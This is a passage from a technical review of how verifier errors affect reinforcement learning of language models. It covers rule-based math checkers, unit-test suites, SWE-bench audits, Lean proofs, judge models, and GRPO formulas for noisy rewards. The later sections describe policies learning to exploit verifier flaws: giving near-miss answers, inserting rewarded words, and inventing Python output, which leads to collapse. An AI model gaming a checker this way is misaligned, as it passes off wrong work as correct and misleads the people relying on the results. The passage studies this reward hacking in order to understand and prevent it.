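The Verl verifier mainly compares strings, while the other two interpret LaTeX, the markup models use to write formulas. In one typical failure, the model answered 45° and the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians.

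Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined answers that a common rule-based verifier had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and 226,000 of the responses had a boxed answer but failed the verifier. The researchers used two language models to check whether each of these answers matched the reference. Both models labelled 87,000 of them (38.5 percent) correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

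The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones, so it isn't the verifier's false-negative rate. The model wrote about a million responses in all. If the verifier accepted every response it didn't reject, and all of those were correct, that rate was about 10 percent. If some of them were wrong, it was higher.

Both studies rely on language models to identify the mistaken rejections. Xin's audit doesn't need to, because the right verdict is known in advance. It rewrites a reference answer, such as ½, without changing its value, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. The verifier then compares the rewritten answer with the original, and any rejection is a proven false negative. A second test changes the value, for example by adding 1 to it, so any acceptance is a proven false positive. The audit used 43 kinds of change and 4,990 reference answers,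 and collected 307,420 verdicts.

The four configurations accepted 53.8, 79.9, 87.3 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites that kept the meaning. The two lowest figures come from different settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. Under its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. For example, it accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop. The configuration that accepted 87.3 percent crashed on the rest rather than rejecting them, and so returned no verdict. Crashes need a different fix from wrong rejections, but both would result in no reward in a training run that gives none without a verdict.

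The highest figure, 95.2 percent, overstates how well the string-comparing configuration performed. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so this score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions. The configuration rejected all of those, and counting them would lower its score to about 87 percent. Models also don't produce these rewrites in the proportions that Xin tested, so none of the four figures can be taken directly as the false-negative rate in a training run.

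The audit also found a false positive that depends on the size of the number. One configuration tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000. When answers were off by one, it accepted none of them if the reference was below 10,000 and all of them if the reference was 10,000 or more, so its average false-positive rate of 16 percent on this test doesn't apply to either group.

### Running the code

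A test suite that tries fewer inputs can miss more bugs. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, while an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited 2,821 programs that passed the original tests during training but failed the extended ones. Only about half were wrong, so the extended tests can't be treated as the true reward either.

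SWE-bench uses larger programs. It gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and runs the project's own tests on the model's patch, or code change. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier counts of wrong patches that passed. In one, 12.75 percent of an agent's 251 patches were wrong but passed. In the other, 7.8 percent of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

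Stricter tests catch more wrong patches. The method in *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds the code that a patch affects and writes tests for it. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 percent. The SWE-ABS researchers had first inspected all 500 tasks and revised or removed the new tests for 53 of them, because those tests required some detail specific to the reference patch. The 20 percent figure still depends on how well they did this, since any such test that remained could reject a correct patch.

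A deliberate search for a checker's errors finds more of them than ordinary use does. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that found a wrong patch that passed for 28.5 percent of the tasks it tried. This figure is the share of tasks whose checker could be exploited, so it gives little indication of how often an honest attempt would produce a wrong patch that passes.

Tests also reject valid programs, often because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in that curated version of SWE-bench. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, including tests that enforced unstated implementation details (35.5 percent) and tests for features that the description left out (18.8 percent). One test file imported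 a function, `get_annotation`, that was not named anywhere in the task, so valid solutions without that function failed immediately. The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. On closer review, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27 percent of all tasks), and engineers judged 249 broken (34 percent). The two reviews differed most over tests that pass incomplete fixes. Engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

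### Checking formal proofs

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers a much stricter check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement, but the kernel does not check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation that omits the requirement that the set be non-empty looks plausible and compiles, but it is false, because an empty set has no point at which the function could attain a maximum. A policy with a valid argument for the intended theorem can therefore never earn the reward.

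Other mistranslations make a problem too easy. For example, if the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Lean's conventions can also cause errors, because division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks for such faults on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them backed by a mechanical proof of the defect. Neither number gives an error rate, since many warnings may be harmless, the same problem can appear in several versions, and about half of the proven defects are improper axioms in a single benchmark.

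Ammanamanchi and colleagues also corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two proving models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected ones. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean allowed a search command to report success without a kernel-checked proof, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

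Compiling proves even less when a model also writes the formal statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Of the 227 translations, 87.2 percent compiled, but two judges accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and confirmed errors in 54. This means more than a quarter of the compiled translations misstated the problem.

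Translating a proof into formal language can even hide the mistake that the proof checker should catch. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations for 2 percent of correct steps and 18 percent of incorrect ones. In 12 cases the translator had corrected a student's small error because a faithful version would not compile. Comparing the translation with a fixed reference version has the opposite weakness of rejecting correct statements that are formulated differently (*SHADOWBENCH*, 2026).

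### Asking a judge

A judge model can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for it. Huang and colleagues tested judges on the responses that the Hugging Face verifier had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter judge not trained for verification found only about half of the correct ones. The best judge, which was trained for verification, found 86 percent, and 90 percent of the responses it accepted were correct. Using it only to recheck the verifier's rejections raised recall on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the mathematics datasets for these verifiers, from 88 to 98 percent and kept precision at 98 percent.

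Judges that decide alone can do worse than rule-based verifiers. On 500 MATH problems, according to Gupta and Joshi, one judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong responses and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. A rule-based verifier accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones, for a J of 0.90. A reward model used as a verifier erred the other way from the judge, accepting only 2.0 percent of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2 percent of correct ones, though the wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to spot. Some judges also accept responses with no content.

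The passing threshold also affects a judge's errors. *Beyond Compilation* accepted a translation only if both judges gave it at least 9 points out of 10. Human reviewers upheld about 96 percent of the acceptances but only 77 to 81 percent of the rejections. Judges of written proofs can be too strict in other ways. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes one that rejected a valid proof for leaving out a routine derivation, and another that expected open intervals where the proof used closed ones, though either works.

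### Why the rates can change during training

Even if both of a verifier's error rates stay fixed, a larger share of its rejections will be mistakes as the policy improves. Suppose a verifier rejects 10 percent of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones. When a quarter of the responses are correct, about 3 percent of its rejections are mistakes. When nine tenths are correct, 47 percent are. *Beyond Compilation* reports that when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, a later review classified only 4 of its 54 rejections as translation errors.

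Error rates also depend on the model being checked and the difficulty of the problem. Huang and colleagues found that recall fell as the answering model became stronger, which they attribute to complex problems that only strong models solve. Gupta and Joshi cite results for a judge that worked without reference answers and caught 68 percent of wrong responses from a weak model but 17 percent from a stronger one. It rejected 49 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent to the easiest quarter.

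The choice of training problems also affects how often the verifier is wrong. Xu and colleagues trained on problems with low recorded pass rates and found that about 20 percent of all rollouts were correct responses that the verifier had rejected. Choosing problems this way selects hard ones, but it also selects problems whose correct answers the verifier fails to recognize.

Training can then make wrongly rewarded responses more common. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, which raised its precision from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent on their fixed test of refused responses. When they used it for training, its rewards tracked GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 steps, then rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell. They detected this by having GPT-4o grade new responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The fixed test could not have revealed it, because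 the test was made before the policy produced the responses that the judge later rewarded wrongly. In Zhang's 400-step runs on MBPP, however, the share of rewarded false positives did not rise.

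## Random errors in the reward

When a verifier's errors are random, its false positive and false negative rates largely determine whether training improves or worsens the policy. Rad and colleagues derived a short formula for this relationship in GRPO. A single wrong verdict changes every advantage in its group, and the formula describes the average of these effects over many rollouts.

### The gap between correct and wrong rollouts

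Let c be the share of rollouts that are correct, f the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. A correct rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − n, and a wrong one with probability f, so the mean reward is

q = c(1 − n) + (1 − c)f = f + Jc

where J is Youden's index, 1 − f − n. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the average advantages:

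correct rollouts: (1 − n − q) / σ = J(1 − c) / σ

wrong rollouts: (f − q) / σ = −Jc / σ

The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is J/σ. Suppose 30 percent of rollouts are correct, and the verifier accepts 20 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 percent of the correct ones. Then J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, the mean reward is 0.41 and its standard deviation σ is 0.49. Correct rollouts get an average advantage of +1.00 and wrong ones −0.43, a gap of 1.42. Without errors the averages would be +1.53 and −0.65, a gap of 2.18, so the errors remove about a third of the gap. In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the gap is J, which is 0.7 here, compared with 1 without errors.

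The formula uses the expected mean and standard deviation, so it is accurate only for large groups.

### Speed and direction

In the simplest version of the model, the share of correct rollouts changes at the rate

learning rate × (J/σ) × [c(1 − c)]²

The last factor is close to zero when nearly all rollouts are correct or nearly all are wrong, so the policy learns fastest on problems of medium difficulty. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether the share of correct rollouts rises or falls. If J is above zero, the share rises toward 100 percent. If J is zero, correct and wrong rollouts have the same average advantage, and the policy drifts randomly. If J is below zero, wrong rollouts have the higher average advantage, and the share of correct ones falls toward zero.

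In the first case, Rad and colleagues conclude that the errors affect how fast the policy learns but not its final result. A verifier that mislabels 40 percent of correct rollouts and 40 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.2. In this model, training with it still leads to a perfect policy, but more slowly.

The delay can be long, especially near the end. The share of wrong rollouts eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² over t steps if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t with any fixed rate of them. Cutting that share to a hundredth would then take 100 times as many steps instead of 10. This is because GRPO inflates the advantages of the last few wrong rollouts when all the others are rewarded, and false negatives limit this effect.

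### How one correct answer crowds out the others

When a problem has several correct solutions, the same model predicts that training will favor one of them. Rad and colleagues group the responses to a prompt into modes, or recurring ways of answering. All correct modes have the same average advantage, but the policy samples a common mode more often, so that mode receives more of the updates.

A correct mode's share of the correct rollouts grows when it is larger than the sum of the squared shares of all the correct modes. With three correct modes at 50, 30 and 20 percent, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first mode grows and the other two shrink until only the first is left. Among wrong modes, the most common one loses probability fastest, so the remaining errors spread out evenly.

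This crowding out happens even without verifier errors, which only slow it down as long as J is positive. It may help explain an earlier finding, cited by Rad and colleagues, that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k) when k was large. Their experiments did not test the prediction. The derivation also assumes that each mode's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas in a real network an update to one solution can change the probability of similar ones.

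### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction about J by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the policy solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the share was 12.8 percent.

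| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In every row, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. The size of the change followed J less closely. A J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a J of 0.3 added only two or three points. One possible reason is that a failing policy may write longer responses. The training software gave no reward to responses over the length limit, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

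The experiment gives less evidence about the performance that training eventually reaches. All the noisy runs with a positive J were still behind the clean run after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether these runs would have caught up.

### Flipping the rewards of whole groups

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards by question, so all four rollouts of a selected question received the opposite reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO with no KL penalty. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 75.9 percent with correct rewards and 72.0 percent with rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions. With rewards flipped for half of the questions, where J is zero, training collapsed.

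The rise from 5 percent to over 70 percent within 150 steps suggests that the model already had much of the necessary skill. Lv and colleagues take this view and argue that a response with a wrong answer can still contain reasoning worth reinforcing. The model was also unlikely to learn particular wrong answers from the flips, because 150 batches of 128 cover at most a third of the problems.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four ways of distributing the same amount of noise. They trained two models on MBPP with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per group, 374 exercises for training and 90 for validation. The reward was the share of an exercise's three tests that the program passed. The noise flipped 10 percent of the test results, either one at a time or in blocks. The table gives the final validation reward, measured with the correct test results.

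| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so small differences are unreliable. Still, on both models, noise that affected the whole group was less harmful than noise that affected rollouts separately.

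Flipping a whole group is mild because it leaves the comparisons within the group intact, apart from their sign. Each reward r becomes 1 − r and the mean μ becomes 1 − μ, so a rollout's distance from the mean changes from r − μ to −(r − μ). The standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A therefore becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

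At p = 0.1, the expected advantage is 80 percent of its original size, and it has the correct sign for any p below one half.

Flips of single rollouts also increase the standard deviation, which further shrinks the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect rollouts. With all-or-nothing rewards, 90 percent of rollouts correct and 10 percent of rewards flipped, the gap is 2.67 if the flips hit whole groups and 2.08 if they hit single rollouts, compared with 3.33 without noise. Single flips can also create differences in advantage between rollouts that are all correct. When all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, their advantages should be zero, but if one of them loses its reward, it gets an advantage of −3.87. At a 10 percent flip rate, about four in five such groups would contain at least one flip.

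Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse, that flipping the rewards of single outputs would slow training but hardly change its result. They used PPO, which does not normalize rewards within a group, so both views may be correct, each for its own algorithm.

Plesner and colleagues then raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs at each rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the validation reward was 0.890 without noise, between 0.882 and 0.885 at rates from 5 to 20 percent, and 0.870 at 30 percent. It fell to 0.806 at 40 percent and 0.355 at 50 percent. The estimates are imprecise; at 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

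With 40 percent noise, the best checkpoints solved 75.6 percent of exercises on the first attempt, compared with 81.4 percent without noise. Given 16 attempts, both solved 89.4 percent. The noise made correct programs less frequent but did not reduce the number of exercises the policy could solve within 16 attempts.

Two features of these runs limit how far the (1 − 2p) rule applies. The noise never changed the −0.25 penalty for a response without a properly marked block of code, so the policy could still learn to format its answers even at a 50 percent flip rate. GRPO also clips large changes in probability, and it does so differently for positive and negative advantages, so a flipped update doesn't always cancel a correct one.

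### Two model verifiers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's validation reward peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. That pattern is typical of overoptimization, and random flips would not produce it.

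Both judges recognized more than 90 percent of the passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The paper's current version does not show that precision matters more than recall, although Gupta and Joshi cite it as advice to put precision first. Each judge graded programs from a different policy, and a weak policy can lower its judge's precision because fewer of its programs are correct. There was also only one run per judge.

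### Where noise lowers the final result

Because developers stop training after a fixed budget, slower learning lowers the final accuracy. The size of the drop varies widely between models. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) trained models using Dr. GRPO with a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent (J = 0.7). Qwen3-4B reached 39.5 percent accuracy on MATH, compared with 52.2 percent without noise, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.0 percent, compared with 52.8 percent. With J at 0.3, the Qwen model's accuracy fell to 24.9 percent, while the Llama model's was 52.6 percent.

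According to Gupta and Joshi, these runs did not use clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about six points. Part of the drop in performance may therefore come from the training setup.

When training includes a KL penalty, random errors in the reward can lower the final accuracy even with unlimited training. Training settles where the penalty balances the effect of the reward, and random errors weaken that effect. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the policy still ends more accurate than it started, but less accurate than it would be with correct rewards.

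The size of this effect depends on β, the weight of the penalty. In their model, each round of training takes the share of correct rollouts from c to

1 / (1 + [(1 − c₀)/c₀] × exp(−J/(βσ)))

where c₀ is the starting share and σ depends on c. With c₀ at 30 percent and the error rates from the earlier example, a β of 1 makes the share level off at about 65 percent, whereas without errors it climbs to nearly 100 percent. With a β of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it comes close to 100 percent in both cases. The formula assumes that every round finds the ideal policy, which real training does not, but it suggests that a weak penalty alone would not cause large losses.

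Some models also tolerate less noise than J predicts. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B was about as robust as Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with correct rewards and was not robust to flipped ones. They attribute this to weaker reasoning ability before training. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The model family alone is unlikely to explain these results, since Llama-3.2-3B was hardly affected by noise in the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues.

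*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more computation can make up for noisy rewards, as it should if noise only slows learning. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and spent the extra computation on more rollouts per prompt. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted, and each increase in computation helped less than the one before.

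This result is evidence against using more rollouts to offset a poor verifier, but it does not refute the model of Rad and colleagues. Larger groups make the estimated advantages less erratic, but the average gap levels off at J/σ. The model predicts that the noisy run will catch up if it continues for more steps, and increasing the group size does not test that prediction.

### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

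J gives equal weight to both error rates, but studies disagree about which kind of error does more harm. In the Python experiment, with J at 0.3, the policy solved 16.0 percent of problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when they were all false positives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that accuracy fell faster as false negatives increased than as false positives increased.

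The formula for the gap may reconcile them. At the same J, the two kinds of error produce different standard deviations σ, depending on how many rollouts are correct. The table gives the gap J/σ for a verifier that makes one kind of error at a rate of 30 percent and never makes the other.

| Share of rollouts correct | No errors | False positives only | False negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |
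| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |

When most rollouts are wrong, a given rate of false positives affects more rollouts than the same rate of false negatives. When most are correct, the reverse holds. The Python model initially solved 12.8 percent of problems, so false positives should have harmed it more. On grade-school problems, the policy may have been right more than half the time for much of training, in which case false negatives would do more harm. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

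The difference between the two kinds of error is smaller in small groups. For a problem with 12.8 percent correct rollouts and a J of 0.3, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. In groups of eight, the averages are about 0.75 and 0.60, because the false negatives leave nearly three quarters of groups without any reward. These averages fit the modest difference in the Python results better than the formula's values do. Rad and colleagues also connect the Python results to their prediction for late training, but that prediction is the opposite, because it says that false negatives slow the final approach to perfect accuracy.

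Plesner and colleagues varied the false-negative and false-positive rates separately in 25 settings, but their design could not show which error does more harm. Each group of rollouts had one random draw for false negatives and another for false positives. If only the false-negative draw produced an error, every result in the group became a fail. If only the false-positive draw did, every result became a pass. Both outcomes erase the differences between rollouts, so they have the same effect on training apart from the formatting penalty. If both draws produced an error, every result flipped. Swapping the two rates therefore doesn't change the probability that a group is normal, erased or reversed.

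### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula can remove the bias from the reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / J

With a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-negative rate of 10 percent, an accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A correct rollout then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These are the rewards a perfect verifier would give. The method uses the same idea as the corrected loss for preference labels and has the same weakness, since dividing by a J of 0.2 multiplies every reward by five, including the chance errors.

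This correction has no effect in GRPO if it is applied before normalization. The correction subtracts f from each reward and divides the result by J. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shift by f, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scaling by J, so each advantage is the same as it would be without the correction.

Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), both applied after normalization. The backward correction needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates and becomes unstable as J shrinks, while the forward correction needs only the false-negative rate.

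Knowing only the false-negative rate n can be enough. Suppose each accepted rollout gets the weight n and each refused one gets −(1 − n). The average weight of a correct rollout is then (1 − n)n − n(1 − n) = 0, and that of a wrong one is fn − (1 − f)(1 − n) = −J, where J = 1 − f − n. If J is positive, the update on average leaves correct rollouts alone and pushes wrong ones down, and the unknown false-positive rate f affects only the size of the push.

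Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected responses to a small model for a second check. When the false negatives depended on the format of the answer, a model trained with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

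El Mansouri and colleagues correct the reward first and then change the divisor. For GRPO, they subtract the variance due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards, and divide by the square root of the result, which estimates the standard deviation of the true rewards. In the example with 30 percent correct rollouts, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.49, of which verifier errors account for 0.28. The remaining 0.21 is the variance of the true rewards, and dividing by its square root restores the gap of 2.18. If the estimated variance is negative, as can happen in a small group, the method uses a small positive number instead.

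For Dr. GRPO, which has no divisor, the correction only divides every advantage by J if the same two rates apply to every prompt, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the shift. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as a lower β would. A mistake in the estimated rates only changes the factor. With simulated noise at a J of 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B unexpectedly scored higher on GSM8K after the correction (71.0 percent) than with perfect rewards (65.7 percent). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularization, but strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty could have had the same effect. A run with perfect rewards and a lower β would help to separate the two explanations.

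The researchers also tried the method with real reward models as verifiers. To estimate each reward model's error rates, they set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, and counted the model's wrong judgments. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53 percent of wrong programs, the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for another. The altered answers may be easier or harder to judge than a policy's own mistakes, so the estimated error rates may not match those during training.

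The GRPO results give a rough idea of how much such scores vary. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran a version that corrected the reward but kept the usual normalization. By their own algebra, this version should train exactly like the uncorrected one. With one reward model, it scored 72.8 percent, the uncorrected version 76.5 percent and the full method 79.1 percent. If two equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, a gain of 2.7 points from the full method could be chance.

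All these corrections assume random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes. They found no test of either approach against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

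## Systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit

A systematic error, unlike a random one, can depend on a feature of the response that the policy can change. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response, but also accepts any response that contains a certain word, and 2 percent of wrong responses contain it. The false-positive rate is then 2 percent, and J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is 0.98. Because responses with the word always earn the reward, updates can make the word more common. If it spreads to every response, the false-positive rate reaches 100 percent and J falls to zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed. False negatives can instead become rarer, as the policy learns to avoid the kinds of correct responses that the verifier rejects.

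### Errors planted in a perfect verifier

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by planting them in a verifier that otherwise made no mistakes. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. Some verifiers rejected correct answers that used (or didn't use) `\[`, the LaTeX mark that opens a displayed formula. Others accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, or any response that contained the word "Certainly" or "python". For comparison, they also trained models with random errors. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each policy solved on a single attempt.

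| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses correct answers with `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Refuses correct answers without `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
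| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe three patterns. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of a run with a perfect verifier but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stops short of that level. In a collapse, it falls. When the verifier refused answers in a particular format, the result was a delay, because the policy learned to avoid the format and then improved as usual. The term "delay" doesn't fit some of the OLMo runs well, though. After 500 steps, the policy was still 8.9 points behind when the verifier refused answers without `\[`, and 13.5 points behind when it refused a random half of all correct answers.

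Accepting near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the policy had learned to give answers close to the correct one, and the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Because nearly every rollout was rewarded, the updates no longer favored exact answers over close ones.

Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, while rewarding "python" led to a collapse. Qwen fell from 20.6 percent before training to 0.6 percent, so it lost nearly all of the skill it already had. Training with the perfect verifier raised it to 85.6 percent. The patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and, in shorter runs, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

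### Why one word did more damage than another

The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, most of it correct. The policy rewarded for "python" instead wrote something like a Python program and made up the program's output. In one example, it gave −33.0534 as the answer to a sum that comes to 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, the feature that sets off the error. They compute each rollout's advantage from the true reward, then average over the rollouts that contain the trigger:

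C(t) = average of A*ᵢ over the rollouts i that contain trigger t

A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and a negative value means they tend to be worse.

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the true advantages are +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. Suppose "Certainly" appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one. Its conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain it, is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.96. The flawed verifier accepts all three, and the policy shifts toward a style that usually accompanies correct answers. Suppose instead that "python" appears in three wrong rollouts, for a conditional advantage of −0.58. The flawed verifier accepts these three and the two correct ones, so each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77 and the other three get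 −1.29. Rollouts without "python" therefore average −0.46, and the policy shifts toward writing Python even though none of the responses containing "python" was correct.

The trigger's initial frequency matters because a trigger that rarely appears has little effect on the updates. To test both factors, the researchers trained OLMo separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. Four of the runs show the main outcomes.

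| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The last phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and it disappeared. The verifier rewarded "Let me verify" whenever it occurred, but correct responses in other styles probably displaced it because they earned the same reward and were more common. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. They spread even when they were rare at first, because they accompanied correct work.

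Gupta and Joshi report that the damage follows the product of conditional advantage and frequency. Egashira and colleagues present the two as separate factors, which fits the four examples better. The products are −0.017 for the phrase that caused a collapse, −0.008 for the harmless one, and 0.011 and 0.033 for the two that caused plateaus, so the true reward neither rises nor falls steadily with the product. The experiment covered only phrases that initially appeared in 5 to 15 percent of responses, so it gives no direct evidence about much rarer triggers.

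The same flaw can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that accepted the word had no effect on it. Accepting near misses, however, made the model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in 10,000. The effect also depends on how often the verifier makes the error. When it accepted "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50 percent, a wrong answer with the word earned half as much on average as a correct answer, and the policy did not exploit the word.

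### A narrower tolerance and a wider refusal

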